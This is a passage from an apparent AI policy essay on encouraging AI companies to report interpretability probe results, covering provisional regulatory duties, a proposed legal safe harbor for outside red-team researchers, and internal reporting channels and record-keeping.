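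A company would also be more willing to report a probe result if it knew what would happen next. For a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, a regulator could require only further testing and tighter security in response. It could specify in advance which results would end those duties. Anthropic did part of this when it described Opus 4's protections as provisional, but it did not specify what evidence would be enough to remove them.

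*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue outside researchers or suspend their accounts for safety testing done in good faith. This would protect people who test a model through its public interface, but it would not give them access to the model's activations.

Protection for reporting does little about a company that inspects its model and doesn't report what it finds. Employees are the most likely to know when this happens. Anthropic gives its staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its policy, and a third party reviews its compliance with the main procedural commitments each year. Both would be more useful if the policy required the company to record internal findings, because a reviewer could then check whether a probe result was missing from the records.
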